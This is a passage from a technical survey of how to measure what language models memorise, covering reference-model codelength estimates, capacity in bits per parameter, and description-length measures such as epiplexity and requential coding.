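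By contrast, the choice of unexposed reference made little difference in their test. A matched model, a model with a different random starting point and a model trained on separate data each separated the sequences perfectly, whereas a copy of the trained model with noise added to its weights scored only 0.58. This suggests that any of the three unexposed references can be used to rank passages by how strongly a model has memorised them. The number of bits still depends on the reference, however. The first three references in the table give this passage 110, 50 and 20 bits, although all three would rank it above a passage with a count of zero.

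A trained model can also need fewer bits than an unexposed reference without memorising anything. A model given extra training on school mathematics problems will need fewer bits for nearly all such problems, including those it never saw. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that a gap in codelength is not by itself a measure of unintended memorisation. If the trained model saves 50 bits on a training problem and 30 on a comparable new one, only about 20 bits are specific to the training problem, but the estimate from Morris and colleagues would be 50.

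Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building the reference along with the trained model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2026) released pairs of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same training, except that one also receives inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The other can serve as a reference of the same size. This works only for the inserted text, and only if that text was not already in the shared training data.

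### What the shorter code misses

Taking the shorter of two codes for a whole passage assumes that one model is better throughout. Suppose the first 32 of the 64 tokens are ordinary prose and the last 32 are names and serial numbers. The reference model encodes the prose in 60 bits and the rest in 140, for a total of 200. The trained model uses 200 bits for the prose but only 30 for the names and numbers, because it has stored them. Its total of 230 bits is more than the reference model's 200, so the count is zero.

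Someone with both models could use far fewer bits by encoding the prose with the reference and the rest with the trained model. That takes 60 + 30 = 90 bits, plus 6 bits to specify which of the 64 positions to switch at. The codelength given both models is therefore at most 96 bits, so the count is at least 200 − 96 = 104 bits instead of zero, as long as the 200 bits for the reference alone are accurate.

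Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection. The second term in the definition is the codelength given both models, and in general one can't drop the reference model from it. When the trained model has the shorter code, the shorter-code rule does drop the reference model, since it sets the second term to L_model alone.

Counting each token separately keeps losses at some tokens from cancelling gains at others. Zhang and colleagues examined 1.72 million token positions across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and found that the top tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive gap. In their example, the digits of a phone number contribute a great deal, but the "is" after "phone number" contributes almost nothing because both models predict it.

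But adding up only the positive gaps overcorrects. The sum is the saving from a code that uses the better model at every token without telling the receiver which one. Reporting the choice could take up to one bit per token, or 64 bits for this passage. Even two equally good models that disagree at random would have positive gaps at many positions. Zhang and colleagues found positive gaps at 47% to 94% of positions, most of them small, and they use the scores to locate likely memorisation, not to count its bits.

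In work on privacy, even an accurate total for a passage can be misleading. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, score each token by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the average of several reference models, with an adjustment for how far the models' predictions differ overall. They tested this on text containing email addresses, passport numbers and other private details. In the two sequences with the highest average scores, the models had mostly memorised the words around the private details. The sequences averaged 0.451 and 0.440, but their private tokens averaged only 0.243 and 0.182.

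Morris and colleagues call for better compressors, which could do more than switch between models. A program that receives the trained model can use it in any way, including giving it a prompt before the passage. If a 30-bit prompt reduced the trained model's codelength from 150 bits to 60, the total would be 90 bits and the count would rise from 50 to 110. But a better way of using the reference model alone would shorten L_ref and lower the count.

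### Repeated passages

Duplicates distort the count in two directions. Adding up the counts for every copy of a passage counts the same stored bits more than once, as with the repeated pictures in the labels example. With 1–2% of passages duplicated, the error in the total may be small, but models often store repeated passages best, so their share of the memorised bits could be larger than their share of the text.

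Text that recurs across the web has the opposite effect on the count for a single passage. Suppose both models have stored a software licence word for word and each need 5 bits to encode a 64-token stretch of it. The count is zero, and all the stored text is classed as shared regularity. This is correct by the definition, because the licence is a regular feature of the web, but the zero would mislead a lawyer who wanted to know whether the model contained the licence.

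Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found that two measures of memorisation can put frequent and rare strings in opposite orders. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language whose grammar they had written. The first measure counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold. The most frequent of three strings reached that threshold after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest after 12. The second measure compared each string's loss with that of a model trained without it, and this reversed the order. The frequent string shared more of its grammar rules with other strings, so even a model that had never trained on it could predict it fairly well.

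### Other baselines

Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called contextual memorisation, based on this comparison. They train a second model on the same data without the string and record the lowest loss it ever reaches on that string. The original model counts as having memorised the string once its loss falls below that level, and the score is the difference as a fraction of that level. If the second model's lowest loss is 200 bits and the original model's loss is 150 bits, the score is 25%.

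This measure is stricter than counterfactual memorisation because it uses the second model's lowest loss on the string, while counterfactual memorisation compares the two models at the same point in training. The second model never trains on the string, but its loss on it usually falls while it learns the language and then rises as it memorises other strings. If that loss has risen to 240 bits when the trained model's loss reaches 150 bits, the fractional gap is 37.5%, but some of that gap comes from the second model getting worse.

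Contextual memorisation compares a model with what the same kind of model could have learned from the rest of the data, and the result can differ sharply from the estimate from Morris and colleagues. Suppose a small model needs at least 260 bits to encode a passage without training on it, and 220 bits after training on it. Training on the passage has saved 40 bits, so contextual memorisation is positive. But if a larger reference model needs only 200 bits, Morris and colleagues' count is zero, because the larger model can predict at least as much of the passage from general patterns.

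Measuring contextual memorisation exactly requires retraining a model for every string. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by substituting an unseen string of the same frequency, after checking that the approximation error was low. The grammar of an artificial language makes it possible to find such a string, but for a paragraph of ordinary English it is much less clear which unseen paragraph should be just as easy to predict.

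*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) presents a measure that needs neither a reference model nor retraining. The method splits a training passage into a prefix and a continuation, then takes the ratio of the continuation's probability after its own prefix to its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If "John Doe" is likely after many prefixes, its high probability after "The murder was committed by" is weak evidence of memorisation. If a continuation takes 20 bits to encode after its own prefix, and its average probability after random prefixes corresponds to 100 bits, its own prefix reduces the code length by 80 bits. The passage is classed as memorised if both the ratio and the probability after the true prefix are above chosen thresholds.

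In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised by reproduction alone failed the stricter test. About 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed it, although each occurs only once in the training data. To check the measure, they trained small models with and without 50 Wikipedia passages. The measure's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which is encouraging, but the two measures still often disagree.

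Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because a prefix can strongly predict its continuation through a rule. "21, 22, 23, 24" makes "25, 26, 27, 28" far more likely than a random opening does, but a model that can count doesn't need to have memorised the sequence. The measure can also miss memorised text that a model produces after many different openings, such as a common legal notice.

Tiwari and colleagues doubt whether the estimate from Morris and colleagues can separate common continuations from memorised ones in practice, since it rests on a quantity that nobody can compute. For common phrases, the reference model largely answers this objection. If it can encode "John Doe" and the surrounding words in only 10 bits, the trained model can't have more than 10 bits of unintended memorisation there. The counting sequence also gets a low count, because a capable reference model can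 continue it. Regularities that the reference model has not learned remain a problem, and adjusting the thresholds or the coding scheme will not identify them.

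## How many bits can a network store?

A model's capacity is the largest number of bits it can be trained to store about its training data. An estimate of capacity based on English text would depend on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this dependence by training models on random strings.

### Random strings

Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The researchers therefore know the true distribution exactly, and the best code for it is the uniform code, which uses 704 bits per string. The strings have no grammar, and no string gives information about another, so a model has nothing to generalise. If it encodes its training strings in fewer than 704 bits each, the bits it saves are memorised.

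A model can also encode a new string in fewer than 704 bits by luck, but rarely in far fewer. The probabilities it gives to all possible strings add up to 1, so at most about one string in a million can be encoded in 684 bits or fewer. If a model encodes a training string in 300 bits, the other 404 almost certainly came from its weights.

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers with the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The models had one to eight layers and trained for a million steps each, using five random seeds to vary details such as the starting weights. When the training set was small, a model could store all of it, so each added string raised the amount stored by 704 bits. Beyond a certain training set size, the amount stored levelled off, and the researchers took that plateau as the model's capacity. A model with about 7 million parameters had a capacity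 of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is enough for about 35,000 complete strings.

Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when the computer used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when it used 32-bit numbers. The abstract of *How much can language models memorize?* gives a rounded figure of about 3.6.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test with a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text. When they trained all its weights on random strings, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier 32-bit figure. The saving on 1,024 random strings from outside the training set stayed below a quarter of a bit per string, so the stored bits were specific to the training strings.

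### Facts, labels and adapters

Other researchers have found lower figures with other kinds of data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and gender. They then trained models on short biographies of these people, written with many different sentence templates. Each person's attributes carry 47.6 bits. For a million people with names drawn from 160 million possible ones, the choice of names adds about 7 bits per person, so the whole set holds about 55 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model must hold from its loss on names and attributes, ignoring the loss on stock phrases such as "was born on".

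They found that models of many sizes, trained on many versions of the data, could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, storing the million biographies would take about 27 million parameters.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of random facts, each a triple like (Paris, capital of, France), and searched for the smallest single-layer transformer that could get every one right. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest models held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

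For their study of grokking, Song and Ye trained small transformers on random labels and found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random sequences of 100 zeros and ones and estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

Tan and colleagues focused mainly on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share as separate files. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. An adapter of a common size for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 10 megabytes of its owner's data.

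| Study | Material stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 1 million steps | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random strings | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 256,000 steps | 2.0–3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 100 exposures | 1 |
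| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 exposures | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | Up to 200,000 steps, unequal exposure | 0.5–1 |

The estimates differ partly because the training data differ. A model trained on random strings only has to memorise them, while a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and recognise the same fact in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li's count includes neither of these. The knowledge in their models is more flexible, though, and after some further training the models could use it to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" In Song and Ye's data, each label of 6.8 bits follows four random input tokens. The model has to tell these inputs apart, which presumably takes up some of its weights, but only the label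 counts towards the total.

### Repetition and training length

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web collection could present a famous fact a million times and an obscure one only once.

Tan and colleagues' model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the training time added only a few per cent, but the total was still rising. The amount stored in a short run therefore depends on how fast the model learns as well as how much its weights can hold.

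Unequal exposure may explain much of the low figure from Nguyen and colleagues. To imitate ordinary text, in which a few words make up much of the total, they showed the second most common of their 100,000 sequences half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. In the longest runs, the model was shown the most common sequence about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times, so much of the training repeated sequences it had already memorised. The loss was also still falling when training stopped.

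Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay, which probably lowered the capacity, but they did not measure capacity without these methods. Tan and colleagues used no weight decay.

The number of exposures a model needs to memorise a sequence also depends on its earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues switched their models to a new set of random sequences halfway through training, and the models memorised the new set faster than the first. Their largest single-layer model learned some of the new sequences after one exposure.

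To test how repetition affects what a model stores in ordinary fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues planted secret eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each, among the training examples for a simple question-answering task. They trained an adapter on the examples three times. It stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. They then trained the same adapter with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. It stored none of the secret numbers, because the model never produced one. Capacity is the most a model can store, and the training method affects how much of it the model uses.

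Other data can also use up a network's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with one part of useful biographies, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Marking the start of the useful text with a special token raised this to half.

### Architecture

Allen-Zhu and Li found that every design they tried stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, including transformers without the MLP layers (the parts that process each token's position separately). After 100 exposures, GPT-2's design stored 1.3 times as much as those of Llama and Mistral. They traced this difference to the more elaborate MLP layers in Llama and Mistral, so the design seems to affect how quickly a model stores facts more than how many it can hold.

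They also tested models that divide their weights among 32 "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. These models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower. Other models use the same weights several times by running the text through the same layers in a loop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this on synthetic biographies, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that looping did not raise the capacity. This makes sense, because a loop adds computation but no weights to store information in.

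How much an adapter can store depends on which layers it is attached to. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of almost the same size. Those attached to MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those attached to attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53 after much shorter training.

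A frozen base model can also limit how much an adapter stores simply because the model's outputs are too small. An adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a base model with random weights, against 2.80 on one trained on Wikipedia. The random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When the researchers let training adjust one extra number that scaled up the outputs, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the Wikipedia model with the same adjustment (2.96). The original gap therefore did not show that adapters rely on what the base model has learned.

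### Precision

Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles the memory the weights take up. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, it raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models. At 8 bits per weight, the models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. At 4 bits per weight, they held only 0.7 bits per parameter.

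A model can adapt to coarse weights if it trains with them from the start. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (*Linger and Lose*, 2026) trained models of about 27 million parameters this way on synthetic biographies. They changed only the precision and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The standard schedule lowers it gradually throughout training, and the alternative keeps it high until the last tenth.

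| Precision during training | Standard schedule | Late drop in learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A weight with three possible values can hold up to log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, so limited capacity can't explain the figure of 0.16 bits per parameter. Changing only the schedule raised it to 0.41. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar instead rounded a finished 16-bit model to 4 bits, it kept only 0.12 to 0.17 bits per parameter, far less than Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7. Models rounded to fewer than 4 bits kept no measurable information.

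### Which bits and which parameters count

In tests by Basareh and colleagues, the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, the number of values that represent each token. They present this as a challenge to the idea that capacity grows in proportion to model size, and suggest that large language models may hold far more knowledge than earlier estimates imply.

However, width leaves out the growth of the embedding table, which has one row of weights for every token. Each person or place in the data has its own token, so the table gets longer as facts about new entities are added. For the largest set, 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the smallest successful model had an average width of 19, with about 4,600 parameters in its attention and MLP layers and about 316,000 in the table. The facts hold about 700,000 bits, or 151.6 bits for each of the 4,600 parameters.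 A 32-bit weight can't hold more than 32 bits, so the table must hold most of the information. Dividing by all the parameters gives 2.18 bits each, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits, and this figure had nearly stopped rising as the sets grew.

Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence as memorised when the model predicts at least 90% of its digits correctly, and they credit the model with all 100 bits. That may be far too much for a sequence that only just passes. Someone who receives 100 digits, knowing that a random 10% are wrong, still needs about 47 bits to correct them, so the digits provide only about 53. But the method gives no credit for a sequence at 85%. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and the net effect is unclear.

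In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments, the choice of formula could change the result for a single model more than fivefold. Late in training, some of their three-valued models became confidently wrong about the month of birth, which they had never learned to predict, while their other predictions hardly changed. In one case, the month took about 23 bits to encode, compared with 3.6 for a blind guess among twelve months. The standard formula adds up the losses on all the attributes, so this one error offset what the model had right about the others, and the model seemed to have lost most of the facts it had stored. That formula gave 0.10 bits per parameter. Limiting the damage to the month gave 0.18, and the compression-based method of Morris and colleagues gave 0.56. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge such models have lost.

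### Lower bounds

The measurements on random strings, facts and labels show what particular training runs achieved, so they are lower bounds on what the same networks could hold with the best possible weights, subject to the uncertainty in Nguyen and colleagues' counting method. The only firm upper bound is the number of bits in the weights. For 16-bit weights, the true capacity is therefore between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter.

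Training may miss the maximum because gradient descent takes small downhill steps and cannot search all possible weights. It also slows down near the limit. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to learn a fixed set of facts rose sharply as they narrowed a model towards the smallest workable width. Random batches made this worse, since one unlucky selection of facts could undo earlier progress. Using every fact at every step allowed smaller models to succeed, as did a wider search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed far more parameters to learn the larger sets.

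The same study contains other signs of unused room. At a width of 8, a model with 16 layers memorised 4,850 facts, less than seven times the 730 memorised by a model with one layer. However, the deeper models were using most of their training budget and might have stored more with a larger budget. OLMo-3, a newer design, needed a width of only 6 to memorise 6,240 facts, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14.

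Basareh and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. Ignoring smaller factors, a million yes-or-no facts would need about a thousand parameters. Each parameter would then have to hold about a thousand bits, so the proof doesn't imply that networks with ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit weights could do the same.

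Too much data can also make the measured capacity too low. Before training, encoding a random string with Qwen2.5-0.5B took 1,068 bits, 364 more than the 704 bits the string contains, because the model's predictions were fitted to real text. Tan and colleagues' method counts information as stored only after an adapter has removed this excess. With 3,200 strings, the adapter stored 2.22 bits per parameter. With 6,400, it never got any string below 704 bits, so the measured capacity was zero. Researchers therefore try several dataset sizes and keep the highest total.

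### An 8-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, or an eighth of a bit for a passage of 64 tokens.

Such a model can't have stored all its training data. Even if the text held only one bit per token beyond the general regularities, storing it would take 15 trillion bits, more than 500 times the capacity. The figure of 3.6 comes from much smaller models and could be quite wrong for one of this size, but the conclusion would still hold, because with 16-bit weights the whole model takes up 128 billion bits, less than 0.01 bits per training token.

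An average of 0.002 bits per token still allows a model to store some passages whole. Suppose a 64-token passage takes 200 bits to store beyond what general regularities supply. One per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity could then hold 1.4 million passages. These would make up only about six in every million tokens of the training data, and the average would be the same whether or not the model had stored them. Nguyen and colleagues mention that commercial language models can recite much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few tokens of its first chapter. At 200 bits per 64 tokens, a book of 100,000 tokens would take about 310,000 bits, or roughly one part in 90,000 of the model's capacity.

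## Can learned structure be measured apart from noise without a reference model?

Random strings make a reference model unnecessary, but only because they contain no structure to learn. For data that mix structure with noise, another approach is to find the shortest complete description of the data and measure how much of that description covers regularities.

### A description in two parts

Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest description of it, provided the description includes the model. This is the minimum description length principle. A two-part code first states a model M and then states the data x with that model's help, so its length is

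L(M) + L(x | M).

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks in 1993. They treated the weights as part of the message and added noise to them during training, so that weights needing less precision took fewer bits to encode. Under this scheme, storing a detail in the weights shortens the total message only if it saves more bits in the data part than it adds to the model part.

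The 1,000 noisy labels, with a 10-bit rule and 286 bits of random flips, have these two-part codes (ignoring a few bits of fixed instructions):

| Model | Model part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is a coin toss | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| The rule, with a 5% flip rate | 10 bits | 286 bits | 296 bits |
| The rule and a list of the flips | 296 bits | 0 bits | 296 bits |
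| A table of all the labels | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |

Moving the flips into the model doesn't shorten the code, because they are random and take 286 bits to record in either part. If we choose the smaller model when two codes are equally long, the shortest code has 10 bits of structure in the model and 286 bits of noise in the data part. This separates structure from noise without a reference model.

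Random data can become part of the structure when it repeats often enough, even though it stays just as random. A phone number of ten random digits takes about 33 bits. Storing it in the model saves nothing if it appears on only one web page. But if it appears on 1,000 pages, the model can store it once, and each page then needs only a few bits to indicate that the number comes next.

*Kolmogorov's structure function* describes this trade-off by giving, for each α, the shortest possible data part when the model part has at most α bits. For the labels, the shortest data part is 1,000 bits at α = 0 and 286 bits at α = 10. After that, each extra bit in the model part shortens the data part by exactly one bit. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) compares this curve with scaling laws, the observed relations between a language model's size and its loss. It treats the curve as a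 theoretical lower bound on the loss for any model design. As the permitted size grows, the model can capture knowledge that appears less often in the data.

### Sophistication

In 1988 Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication, which measures the structural part of a single string x. In one version, it is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set in which x is a typical member. Typical means that, given the set, the shortest way to describe x is essentially to state its position in a list of the members. For labels with exactly 50 flips, a suitable set contains every list of labels that breaks the rule in 50 places. Describing the set takes little more than the 10 bits for the rule, and picking out one member takes 282 bits. A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length.

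Finzi and colleagues explain why sophistication is hard to use. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. High sophistication implies high complexity, so the same limit applies to proofs of sophistication. Strings with a lot of structure exist, but nobody can prove that a given string is one of them.

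Sophistication also assumes unlimited computing time, and simply adding a time limit makes it useless. The model part could then be a general-purpose interpreter that stops when time runs out, and the data part could be a short, fast program that outputs the string. The same interpreter would work for every string, so all strings would have about the same small sophistication.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues instead define structure for a random dataset X and an observer with limited time T. They consider every program P that can, within that time, both calculate the probability of a dataset and generate samples. The best program, P*, minimises the expected length of the two-part code:

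|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. Ties go to the shorter program. The two parts are then

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the structural part;
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the random part.

"Epiplexity" is short for "epistemic complexity". If the labelling rule is fixed and each dataset has new flips, the labels have an epiplexity of about 10 bits, plus some fixed overhead, and a time-bounded entropy of about 286 bits. A program that contained one dataset's flips would do badly on the others, so averaging over datasets rules it out.

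Epiplexity therefore measures something different from unintended memorisation. It is the amount of structure a limited observer can learn from data, and it does not identify which examples a given model has stored. The epiplexity of a set of web pages is the same whether or not a particular network has memorised a phone number from one of them.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom strings. A million bits generated from a random 256-bit seed have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits and, like the pseudorandom label flips, a small Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

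The proof is by contradiction. If a fast program could usually encode the generator's output in 20 bits fewer than its length, it could also be used to distinguish that output from truly random strings, because at most about one in a million of those has so short a code. But by definition, no fast test can distinguish a secure generator's output from random strings. Knowing the generator doesn't help an observer who doesn't have the seed.

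This result assumes that secure generators exist, which modern cryptography also assumes but nobody has proved. Under similar assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but their lower bound on that growth is only logarithmic in the data's length. Experiments in training networks provide the evidence that natural data contain far more structure than that.

### The area above the final loss

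Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They estimate the length of a description of the training run, because the length of a full list of weights would greatly overstate what a large network has learned from a little data.

Prequential coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1984, is one way to measure learned structure apart from noise without a reference model. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's probabilities, and both then train on that batch. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. By the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on each batch before the networks train on it, which is the area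 under the loss curve.

To isolate the network's share, one subtracts the bits that the finished network would need for the same data. What remains is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network trains on six batches of 1,000 tokens, with these losses in bits per token:

| Batch | Loss before training on it | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
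| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |

The whole message takes 33,000 bits. The finished network would encode the six batches in 18,000, so the estimate for the network is 15,000 bits. The estimate is small for both very random and very simple data. If the tokens were random, the loss would stay at 11 bits per token and the estimate would be zero. If the text were one token repeated, the loss might fall to nearly zero within 100 tokens, and the estimate would be at most about 1,100 bits.

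For a full estimate, Finzi and colleagues train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. They keep the combination of size and training time that gives the shortest two-part code within the compute budget, which covers both training the network and running it on the data.

They acknowledge that the method is not rigorous. Like the estimate of unintended memorisation, it subtracts one upper limit on a Kolmogorov complexity from another, so the result may not be an upper limit. It also relies on a theorem that guarantees that a program of roughly the right length exists, but not that the program runs within the time limit.

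### A teacher and a student

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces an actual code for a network without using bits to encode the noise in its training data. The method uses two networks, a teacher and a student, normally with the same design and starting weights. The teacher trains on real data, and the student trains on data that it generates itself and the teacher helps to select.

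At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the sender and receiver share. The sender picks one in a way that makes the choice equivalent to a random sample from the teacher, and sends only the candidate's number. The receiver, who has a copy of the student, regenerates that candidate and trains the copy on it, without needing the teacher or the real data.

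Apart from a small overhead, the number takes as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities Q and the student's probabilities P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ Q(x)/P(x).

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's own. For a coin toss, if the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Once the student also gives 0.5, the divergence is zero, whereas prequential coding would still use one bit for every toss. The sum of the divergences over all training steps is the student's codelength.

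Sending a network this way is usually impractical, because the number of candidates to try grows exponentially with the divergence. But measuring the codelength requires only sampling from the teacher, and takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither coding method naturally gives a signal for each batch that is easy to compute and could guide training directly.

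In tests with 100-million-parameter networks, Qiu and colleagues found that requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding did before the subtraction. In comparisons by Finzi and colleagues, the prequential estimate was usually still several times larger than the requential one after the subtraction. The two estimates mostly ranked datasets similarly, but they are not guaranteed to.

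Qiu and colleagues also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. A network with more weights can therefore have a shorter description than a smaller one that predicts equally well. However, the codelength describes the student and can only grow during training. If the student learns something and later forgets it, those bits still count, so the total can exceed the information in the final weights.

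### Repeated training data

Prequential coding assumes that each batch is new when the network encodes it. On a second pass through the data, the loss on a batch may be lower because the network memorised that batch on the first pass.

Suppose a network trains repeatedly on 1,000 random strings of 704 bits each until it can reproduce them all. The loss stays at 704 bits per string during the first pass and falls to zero by the end. The area between the training curve and the final loss is therefore at least 704,000 bits, all of it noise. Using the final loss on new random strings as the baseline doesn't help, because that loss averages at least 704 bits. The training curve would lie below it for much of the run, and the estimated structure would be negative.

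Requential coding has a related problem, because a teacher that memorises details of its data can pass them on to the student. Qiu and colleagues trained for many passes on 100 million tokens and calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the loss on new data, equal to the training loss plus a penalty that grows with the codelength per token of real data. With repetition, the training loss kept falling but the penalty rose faster, so the limit was lowest after about one pass. They therefore trained for only one pass on each dataset when comparing datasets, to keep the networks from memorising random content.

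### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. They estimated both kinds of information for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

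| Rule | A cell's next value | Training loss | Random part | Structural part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | Maximal | About zero |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

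All three datasets are trivial for an observer with unlimited time, because a tiny program can calculate the final row exactly from the starting row. The programs for rules 30 and 54 are almost the same, but for the networks, rule 30 produced only noise, while rule 54 produced patterns that move along the row and collide in ways a network can partly learn to predict.

A larger compute budget can also reduce the structural part. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. The estimated epiplexity rose with the budget as the direct networks learned more about the patterns. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave a shorter total description, and the estimate dropped abruptly. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the simple rule itself. Finzi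 and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where networks can't feasibly learn such a simple rule.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, although the images contained the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets.

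In a similar comparison, Qiu and colleagues added random strings and simple repeating strings as controls. Both had little structure, images had much more, and text had the most. Without the subtraction, prequential coding gave similar figures for random strings, images and text, because noise made up most of the total for each.

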